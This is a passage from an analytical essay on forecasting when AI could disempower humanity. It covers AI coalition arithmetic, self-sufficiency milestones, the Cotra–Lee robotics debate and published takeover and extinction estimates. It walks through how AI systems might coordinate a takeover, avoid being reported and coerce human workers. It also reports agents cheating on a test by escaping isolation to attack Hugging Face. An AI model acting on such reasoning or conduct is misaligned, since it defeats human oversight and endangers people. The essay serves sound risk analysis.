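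Copies may all make the same decision, which does give them one large advantage. Suppose a plot needs six AI systems, and each has a 15 percent chance of reporting it to humans. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.85^6, or about 38 percent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 85 percent.

Systems with different goals would also have to divide what they won. Suppose that four systems have a 60 percent chance of taking over together, and that each values controlling the whole world at 100, a quarter of it at 25, failure at 0, and its present situation at 20. None would join, because the expected value of joining is only 15 (0.6 × 25). A single system with the same values would try to take over alone even with a 30 percent chance, half that of the group, because its expected value would be 30 (0.3 × 100).

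The result changes if the systems' goals are easy to satisfy. For a system whose only goal was to keep one laboratory running forever, a quarter of the world might be worth almost as much as all of it. Joining the alliance would then be worth nearly 60, and it would make sense for every member whose goals were as easy to satisfy.

Even a fair division would require trust, because no court could enforce the agreement after AI systems had taken over the world. A member of the alliance that expected the strongest to betray the others might do better to warn humans, especially if humans offered a reward. AI systems might overcome this lack of trust by inspecting one another's code or by jointly building a successor that would enforce the deal. If they fought one another after taking over, humans would still have lost power, so a milestone for disempowerment should not require the alliance to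 last.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an alliance among AI systems. Systems working for rival companies could push people out simply by competing with each other. A forecaster can reasonably count these systems together when estimating how much of the economy depends on humans, but should not infer from the total that they could carry out a plot together.

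## Self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone

Another way to treat the world's AI systems as one group is to ask whether they could carry on without people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. People were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived, and she wanted a milestone less open to dispute. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

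### If every human died

Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power stations and data centres, and eventually to replace them. To grow, the AI systems could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. When they ran out of such improvements, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and construct new buildings and power stations to house and run the finished chips.

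The word "indefinitely" makes the definition very demanding. Over centuries, AI systems would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science far beyond what people know now. AI systems that kept their chip factories running for eighty years but then couldn't replace an exhausted mineral would not have been self-sufficient.

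In another respect the test is easy, because with all humans dead, nobody is bombing the power stations or cutting the cables. A population of AI systems could pass it and still lose a war against living humans.

AI could also be capable of running the whole chain and still fail the test. If people had kept power station maintenance for themselves, there might be too few robots to keep the grid running after those people died. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the test, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years, since AI companies could take over any part of the chain that was slow to automate. Anyone who expects a longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future, and she wants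 a forecasting target to expose such disagreements. A couple of years seems optimistic for mines and electricity grids, whose owners replace equipment much more slowly than software companies do.

Cotra also considered a more direct target, the date when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. She finds this date much more confusing to forecast, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. Self-sufficiency is better defined and still closely connected to the danger.

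This milestone isn't perfectly defined, though. Nobody can run the test, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. People could at least test parts of the chain, for example by keeping all staff out of one chip factory for a month.

### Killing everyone and taking control

AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would destroy itself too. AI Impacts made this argument in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. Power stations need human operators and a supply of spare parts. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and engineers learn much of how to make new ones through apprenticeship rather than from written instructions. An AI system could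 try to acquire all these skills first, but it would need to practise them to be confident in them, and people would notice an AI manufacturing chips much more easily than one lying about its goals.

Under this argument, AI might still survive a gap in processor production. With no human customers left, it could run a tenth of its processors and keep the rest as spares. If each processor lasted six years in use and didn't degrade in storage, the supply would last sixty years, though the power grid would probably fail long before that.

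An AI system might also overestimate its own skills and kill everyone by mistake, or not care whether it survived. AI Impacts responds that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone, but acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide. So AI needs to be self-sufficient only if it is to exterminate humanity and survive afterwards.

AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient to take control, so disempowerment-capable AI could arrive years before self-sufficient AI. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and AI that controlled governments could likewise pay, deceive or threaten people into running its power stations. Cotra accepts that AI might keep firm control of the world while still needing humans for important physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

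### RAND's four requirements for extinction

A 2025 RAND analysis of whether AI could cause human extinction arrived at a similar condition. Michael Vermeer, who led the analysis and also wrote RAND's study of ways to stop a rogue AI, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

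Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, which industry already knows how to make, would leave the whole planet uninhabitable.

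Vermeer's team concluded that AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

AI needs the last of these because a plague would kill its maintainers while survivors were still hiding. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's judgement that by then the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down". RAND's condition is weaker than Cotra's because AI would only have to keep running until it had found the survivors.

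*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that people seldom seize power by killing everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000. The Dutch also faced an army that could occupy their country, and AI would need some equivalent. But the objection is right that control takes far less killing than extinction does. AI with lasting control could use human labour to make itself self-sufficient, and extinction might follow decades or centuries later. RAND's list is therefore a poor guide to when AI could disempower humanity.

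### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. She debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026) with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee thought her timeline was much too short and gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never arrive at 10 or 20 percent.

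Lee bases his forecast on his experience writing about robots. In about 2020, he visited a university where Starship's robots were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company was far bigger but its robots still weren't everywhere, and Lee couldn't say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but he expects the company to need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

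Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, but disagree about whether their bodies or their brains limit them more. Lee emphasises bodies, noting that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks brains are the bigger bottleneck, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful without better hands. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might first have to fit machines with bigger knobs.

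A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries, whereas a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. This seems a more serious problem for Cotra than hands. Suppose every robot breaks after seven days' work. If another robot needs one day to repair it, a seventh of all robot labour goes into repairs. If the repair takes seven days, the robots can only repair one another.

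**Scale.** Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra suggested that factories might already be making about 10,000 humanoids a year, and asked whether people should extrapolate if production doubled annually. Doubling from 10,000 gives these figures:

| Years from now | Robots made that year | Total made so far |
|---|---|---|
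| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 630,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 13 | 82 million | 164 million |
| 14 | 164 million | 328 million |

If production doubled every year from 10,000 robots a year, it would reach 100 million a year after about 13.3 years. To get there in ten years, it would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year. Cotra's milestone might not require so many robots. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, and a robot that worked around the clock would work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee. The 20 million robots made in ten years of doubling could therefore be enough, provided they rarely broke down.

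The arithmetic is also consistent with Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years. He accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but he doesn't think anyone has yet built a robot worth mass-producing. Cotra thinks the doubling may already have begun.

**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because a chip shortage is holding AI companies back and automation could relieve it. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments.

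Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly for when something breaks. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the supply chain also includes mines, logistics and thousands of components for which nobody has much reason to build specialized automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Her forecast therefore depends on having many robots that can do unfamiliar jobs.

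AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research until it produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades to develop. Neither has much evidence about when this could happen. The possibility is a reason to give early dates some probability even if robotics progresses slowly.

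*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a far longer estimate, concluding that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could speed it up considerably. Yamakawa listed 21 things AI would need, including self-repair and the ability to find raw materials, and had several language models rate the difficulty of each. The estimate is weak evidence about dates because the ratings drew on the models' general knowledge, not on engineering studies or trends in robot production.

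### How many humans would AI still need?

Cotra calls full self-sufficiency a late milestone and expects weaker versions to be more useful to policymakers. One version allows the AI a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical tasks it tells them to. Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing people like this a decade or more before robots could replace them, if they were willing. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, possibly tens of millions, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile to do the 1 percent of the job that the machines can't, and others have to climb telephone poles and work in crawl spaces all over the world.

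The number of workers AI still needs affects how much bargaining power people have. A strike could cripple AI if it needs 50 million workers, but if it needs only 500, it might bribe or coerce enough of them, or find volunteers. Yamakawa notes that humanity might deliberately delay self-sufficiency to keep this leverage. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, estimate the minimum number of people it needs, and track that number as it falls.

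In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she grades automation by what would happen to output if people stopped working. At "adequacy", machines could produce something on their own, however slowly. Farming is nowhere near this, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero. At "parity", removing the AI would slow production more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", production would speed up without people, just as a human partner now hinders a chess program.

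In AI production, which includes chips, factories and power stations, supremacy comes well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient. Cotra expects that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Takeover could become possible long before supremacy, and the scale doesn't specify whether that would be before or after adequacy.

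### What robots could do in November 2026

Robots improved quickly in the autumn of 2026, which helps with some of these disagreements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the model's success rates on more than 200 real tasks were 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, though Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

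One failure in 25 is impressive for a humanoid, but if a job required 20 such steps in a row and the failures were independent, the robot would finish it only 44 percent of the time. A person would have to deal with the rest. Lee expects this arrangement to last, with machines doing 95 to 99 percent of a job.

The evidence on robot hands is more encouraging for Cotra. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 percent, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 percent. The dustpan gain may be smaller than it looks, because Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives 32 percent for a dustpan task with an earlier model, though possibly under different conditions. The earlier model could unscrew a light bulb 92 percent of the time but screw one in only 36 percent of the time.

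Robots may also need less of a sense of touch than Lee supposes. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after training on human demonstrations. Restoring a worn lithography machine is much harder than either task, but the designer had chosen these tasks because he expected such robots to fail at them.

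General-purpose language models can now also operate robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The scoring therefore rewards learning from a little practice, which robots would need to do for the unfamiliar jobs in Cotra's forecast.

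Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best score on its index of robot control rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The top two systems were language models, which beat every system designed specifically for robots. Robot bodies can hardly have improved that much in three months, so this is good evidence for Cotra's view that robots' brains were a major bottleneck.

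The index measures a system's odds of beating an older control program called π0, so the ninefold rise doesn't mean that robots can do nine times as much. If those odds rose from about 11 to 1 to 104 to 1, the leading system's win rate rose from about 92 to 99 percent. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent. That is a large gain for three months, but robots remain slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

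Language models also still depend on other software to move robots. Anthropic found that leading models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test in which four general models did worse than a specialised program at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to grip the handles.

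A robot that misunderstands a situation can do more harm than a clumsy one. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well in writing, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, one of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real rates would differ. They also collected old predictions about household robots, including a Wall Street analyst's claim in 1983 that the real market was ten years away. Those predictions are a good reason to be wary of any ten-year forecast, though they come from a time when no general-purpose model could control a robot.

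None of these tests measured how long a robot lasts, what it costs to repair, or how quickly factories can make more, which are the figures Lee said he would watch. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him he was wrong, even if their hands were still bad. Cotra said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would push back her forecast for the robot route, but there is no sign of stagnation so far.

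## Dates and probabilities given by forecasters and surveys

Cotra and Lee argued about measurable quantities, such as how fast factories make robots. Most published figures about AI and human control come instead from direct judgement, where someone considers the evidence and picks a number that seems right. Some of these figures are for when AI will be able to take over, some for the probability that it will do so by a certain year, and some for the probability that it will ever cause a catastrophe. People often compare them as if they measured the same thing.

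### One worked example

Suppose three forecasters hold the views in this table. The numbers are invented, and takeover is the only catastrophe they consider.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is able to take over by the end of 2030 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| If so, it does take over by then | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Takeover by the end of 2030 | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Takeover after 2030 | 20% | 4% | 28% |
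| Takeover ever | 30% | 5% | 30% |

Ana and Ben agree about the technology, but Ana thinks a takeover by 2030 is ten times as likely as Ben does. She must expect capable systems to be more willing to try to take over than he does, or people to be worse at stopping them. Ana and Carla agree about the eventual danger but not about when it will come. Carla thinks a takeover by 2030 is a fifth as likely as Ana does, but she would look three times as worried if a newspaper quoted her 30 percent for all time beside Ana's 10 percent for 2030.

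To convert a date for the capacity into a chance of takeover, a reader also needs estimates for the second row, which covers opportunity, motive and human resistance. Converting a chance by 2030 into an eventual chance requires a view of everything that happens after 2030. Forecasters rarely publish those estimates or their view of the later period.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that a "timeline" might lead up to, including a point of no return, a visible takeover and the death of every human.

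### When could AI do it?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Few people have published a date for when that will change. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, has come closest to giving one.

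In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano gave maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He was describing AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Greenblatt's threshold, a 25 percent chance of a successful takeover, is far lower, so Christiano's probability for AI that meets it should be at least as high.

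Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence that AI can reason through hard, well-defined problems, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a long conflict with people trying to stop it.

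Other forecasters give dates for AI that outperforms experts, without saying whether it could take over. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagree about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent. Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agree that their disagreement is not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

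Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027. He also considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. The two judgements are consistent, because AI that could do the research might arrive late in the year, or people might still be able to control it.

Forecasting superintelligence from a date for AGI requires an estimate of the gap between them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 percent chance that this gap will be under two years, 50 percent that it will be under ten, and 75 percent that it will be under fifty. The post is considering a superintelligence that, given its own laboratories and factories, could produce a century of technological progress in a year. If AGI arrived in 2030, there would be an even chance of superintelligence by 2040 and a one in four chance that it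 would not arrive until 2080 or later. AI might be able to take over at any point between AGI and superintelligence, or even before AGI.

### Cotra's odds for the end of 2026

At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 2.5 percent chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of the year, and a 0.5 percent chance of what she called unrecoverable loss of control. She used her usual definition of self-sufficient AI, which is AI that could carry on indefinitely without people. Unrecoverable loss of control would require a population of AI systems to be operating outside the control of any human or organisation, and to be so secure that the US military could not destroy it or regain control of it, however well coordinated the attempt.

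This second event falls slightly short of disempowerment. AI systems that held one impregnable industrial base would meet the definition even if people still ran the rest of the world. The definition also requires them to withstand only one country's armed forces, whereas a prepotent system would have to withstand all of humanity.

Cotra thought either event would probably follow from the automation of AI research. She gave that automation a 10 percent chance, defining it as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and see its progress slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5 percent chance to AI that could beat the world's leading expert in any field at similar speed and cost.

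If loss of control could come only through automated research, her numbers would imply a 5 percent chance (0.5 ÷ 10) that it would follow automation before the year ended. That doesn't mean she considered automated AI research 95 percent safe, because her forecast didn't cover anything that went wrong after that year. If automation happened in November, for example, the forecast would cover only the few weeks that followed.

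Her more ordinary forecasts can be scored. For 2025 she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark results and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue, predicting about $17 billion a year when the figure reached $30.5 billion. Scoring a 0.5 percent forecast provides almost no information about its accuracy. If 2026 ends without a loss of control, a forecaster who gave a 0.5 percent chance of one will have assigned 99.5 percent to the actual outcome, and a forecaster who gave 5 percent will have assigned it 95 percent. The ratio is 1.05, so the outcome would be only very weak evidence for the lower forecast.

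Cotra helped investigate an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, August 2026), she says that 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The percentage describes how close the incident felt to a takeover, not an updated probability that one will happen.

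That is an estimate of distance and doesn't give a probability. Someone halfway up a mountain may have much less than a 50 percent chance of reaching the top, or may be almost certain to. The incident is still good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes. But the agents were trying to get a better score, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked.

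### From 22 percent to a coin flip

Christiano has published takeover estimates three years apart, and they are hard to compare. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with no deadline. He assigned 15 percent to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 percent to cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter AI and a takeover eventually follows. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns this breakdown into diagrams. He expected nearly all of the risk to fall within ten years of AI that could make human labour obsolete.

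The 22 percent estimate assumed realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. In the discussion that followed, Christiano first said it might be 50 percent with no policy effort. He then corrected this, saying that the 50 percent assumed no effort of any kind to avoid takeover and applied to systems that humans build, so it should be compared with the 15 percent estimate. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought the eventual chance might be 80 to 90 percent. He also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world, since companies take some precautions just to make a product that works.

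In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Any attempt to stop them, even by the American president, would be as futile as an ordinary person's attempt to stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

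His estimates of 22 and 50 percent are not directly comparable, because the first assumed realistic precautions and the second assumes maximum speed. His 50 percent estimate from 2023 is not a good match for the second either, because companies can develop AI as fast as possible and still do some safety work. The clearest change is in the timing. His 2023 estimates covered a takeover at any time, and by 2026 he thought there was a high risk of one before the end of 2029. If his three-year estimate with realistic precautions is now above 22 percent, his estimate for all time must have risen too, since it includes those three years.

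Patel asked about the risk of takeover or disempowerment, and Christiano said that for the next twelve months it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. He thinks superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving in that time. If a takeover required superintelligence and the risk without such precautions were 20 percent, a takeover would follow within the year in 60 percent of the cases where superintelligence arrived. That would be consistent with his opinion that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

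Christiano's 10 percent is twenty times Cotra's 0.5 percent, even though the event he defines is, if anything, harder to bring about than hers. The forecasts cover almost entirely different periods, and he had ten more months of evidence. He was already warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in a statement when he joined the OpenAI board, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

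None of these figures is precise. In 2023 Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33, 50 or 66 percent to the same question on different days. Such day-to-day variation could explain a change from 22 to 30 percent, but not a forecast that moves the danger to within three years.

### Estimates of extinction

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed that it could and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate was the most widely reported of September 2026. GDN Online adds that he called the risk from existing models low and didn't explain how extinction would happen.

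Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a lower limit, so his estimate could be 11 percent or 60 percent. It also leaves out any takeover that people survive. In Christiano's 2023 figures, most humans died in roughly half of the takeovers. If Hubinger thought that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, and that AI would cause extinction only through takeover, his estimate for takeover would be above 20 percent.

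The share of a person's probability of AI doom that consists of extinction by 2050 can vary widely. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12 percent and extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more, a share of at least three quarters. Someone who commented on his figures gave a similar probability of extinction by 2050, 10 percent, but put doom at 60 percent, which makes the share one sixth.

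Estimates of the probability of "doom" are hard to compare, partly because people define the word differently. Axios notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates from several well-known people. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25 percent, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, and offers 1 to 40 percent as an example. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent.

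### Surveys and a tournament

Famous people who volunteer an estimate may be unusually worried, so it helps to ask many people the same question. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, roughly 15 percent of those it invited. It asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents saw different versions of the question.

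| Cause and period | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |

These answers are inconsistent with each other. Catastrophe through loss of control is only one kind of catastrophe that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. The means were much higher than the medians, at about 14 to 19 percent, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Depending on the version of the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

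The question's wording is unusually close to a disempowerment milestone because it includes a permanent loss of power that people survive. But it combines disempowerment with extinction, so readers can't tell how much of the 5 percent is extinction. The researchers also answered in 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed Christiano.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events, and 80 experts on various threats. They spent months exchanging arguments. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a takeover that spared most of humanity didn't count, and the tournament's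 low numbers don't contradict the survey's higher ones.

Months of argument hardly brought the two groups' forecasts closer together. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030, but AI did it in 2025. This is a good reason not to treat the 0.38 percent estimate for extinction as reassuring, though it doesn't show that the groups' extinction forecasts are wrong.

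### Why betting doesn't settle it

Forecasters on prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold gain or lose points or play money based on their accuracy. This incentive works well for elections but badly for AI takeover, because a forecaster who correctly predicts a takeover will probably never get to use the winnings. A forecast of zero scores best in every future where the points still matter. The odds on such a question should therefore be lower than what forecasters really believe, by an unknown amount.

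A direct bet can partly avoid this if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic pays a worried forecaster $100 now, and the forecaster repays a larger sum in a year if there has been no takeover. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10 percent breaks even by repaying about $111, since 0.9 × 111 is about 100. A sceptic who believes it is 0.1 percent breaks even at $100.10. Both expect to gain from any repayment in between.

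But the gap between them is about the size of an ordinary interest rate. Either person might accept or refuse a bet because of what they could earn elsewhere, or because they feared the other wouldn't pay. One doubter offered to bet Cotra up to $10,000 against short AI timelines and suggested that investments and loans might make the terms work for both. Such bets are much more informative about large disagreements, such as Yampolskiy's with almost everybody, than about whether a risk is 1 percent or 5 percent.

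### Should anyone give a number?

Some sceptics object to giving probabilities at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a probability implies expertise, especially when it comes from someone with Hubinger's job title. Nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, also calls any figure a wild guess, though he says AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

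Gold is right that the public can easily misunderstand these numbers. Axios observes that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board an aeroplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Hubinger also has no data comparable to the tests and earlier flights that an engineer would use to estimate an aeroplane's chance of crashing.

Even without a number, a government deciding whether to delay a powerful model has to judge whether the danger is large enough to justify the delay. LeCun's comparison is also a forecast, since it sets a rough upper limit on the risk. Rough numbers also make disagreements visible, whereas "a serious risk" could describe both MacAskill's 1 percent and his 40 percent. The sensible response to Gold's complaint is to give a range, define exactly what is being forecast, and say that the figure is a judgement.

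### Starting from similar events

Forecasters who distrust intuition can start with how often comparable events have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff does this with reference classes, which are groups of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to. One class is the appearance of species much more capable than those around them, as when humans arrived somewhere and large animals died out. Another covers inventions that seemed threatening, and a third covers defective products, including cars and recalled meat.

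The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period. A dash means that the group offers no estimate of that kind.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources taken |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered disease | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also gets a range of 5 to 60 percent for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between these ranges.

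The figure for inventions shows how little data can lie behind such a number. Humanity has survived every invention so far. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way of expressing ignorance about an unknown rate. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

The estimated probability is about 6 percent if seven past inventions count as threatening, and 0.6 percent if 81 do. Assuming instead that every rate is equally likely at the start changes the formula to 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of threatening inventions, and nearly doubles both estimates. The result therefore depends on a subjective list and a choice of starting assumption. It also relies on a single observation, that people are still here, and nobody could have observed otherwise.

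The resource figures have a different problem because they can be read in two ways. A 20 percent share could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of all resources, which might leave humans firmly in charge of the rest. It could also mean a one in five chance that AI controls all of them, and only this reading gives a 20 percent chance of takeover.

Critics call the general weakness "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers with the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff finds this informative but not damning, because some comparisons are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which one a forecaster relies on. That is fair, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the comparison chosen. Treating AI as a new species gives a chance of extinction more than 1,200 times as high as treating it as another threat like an asteroid. Deciding which it resembles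 means settling whether AI will have goals of its own and outcompete people, which the forecasters already disagreed about.

Reference classes are more useful against extreme views. Most of his reference classes don't support a probability of doom above 50 percent, so someone who puts it at 99.99 percent needs a strong argument that AI is unlike all of them.

### The estimates side by side

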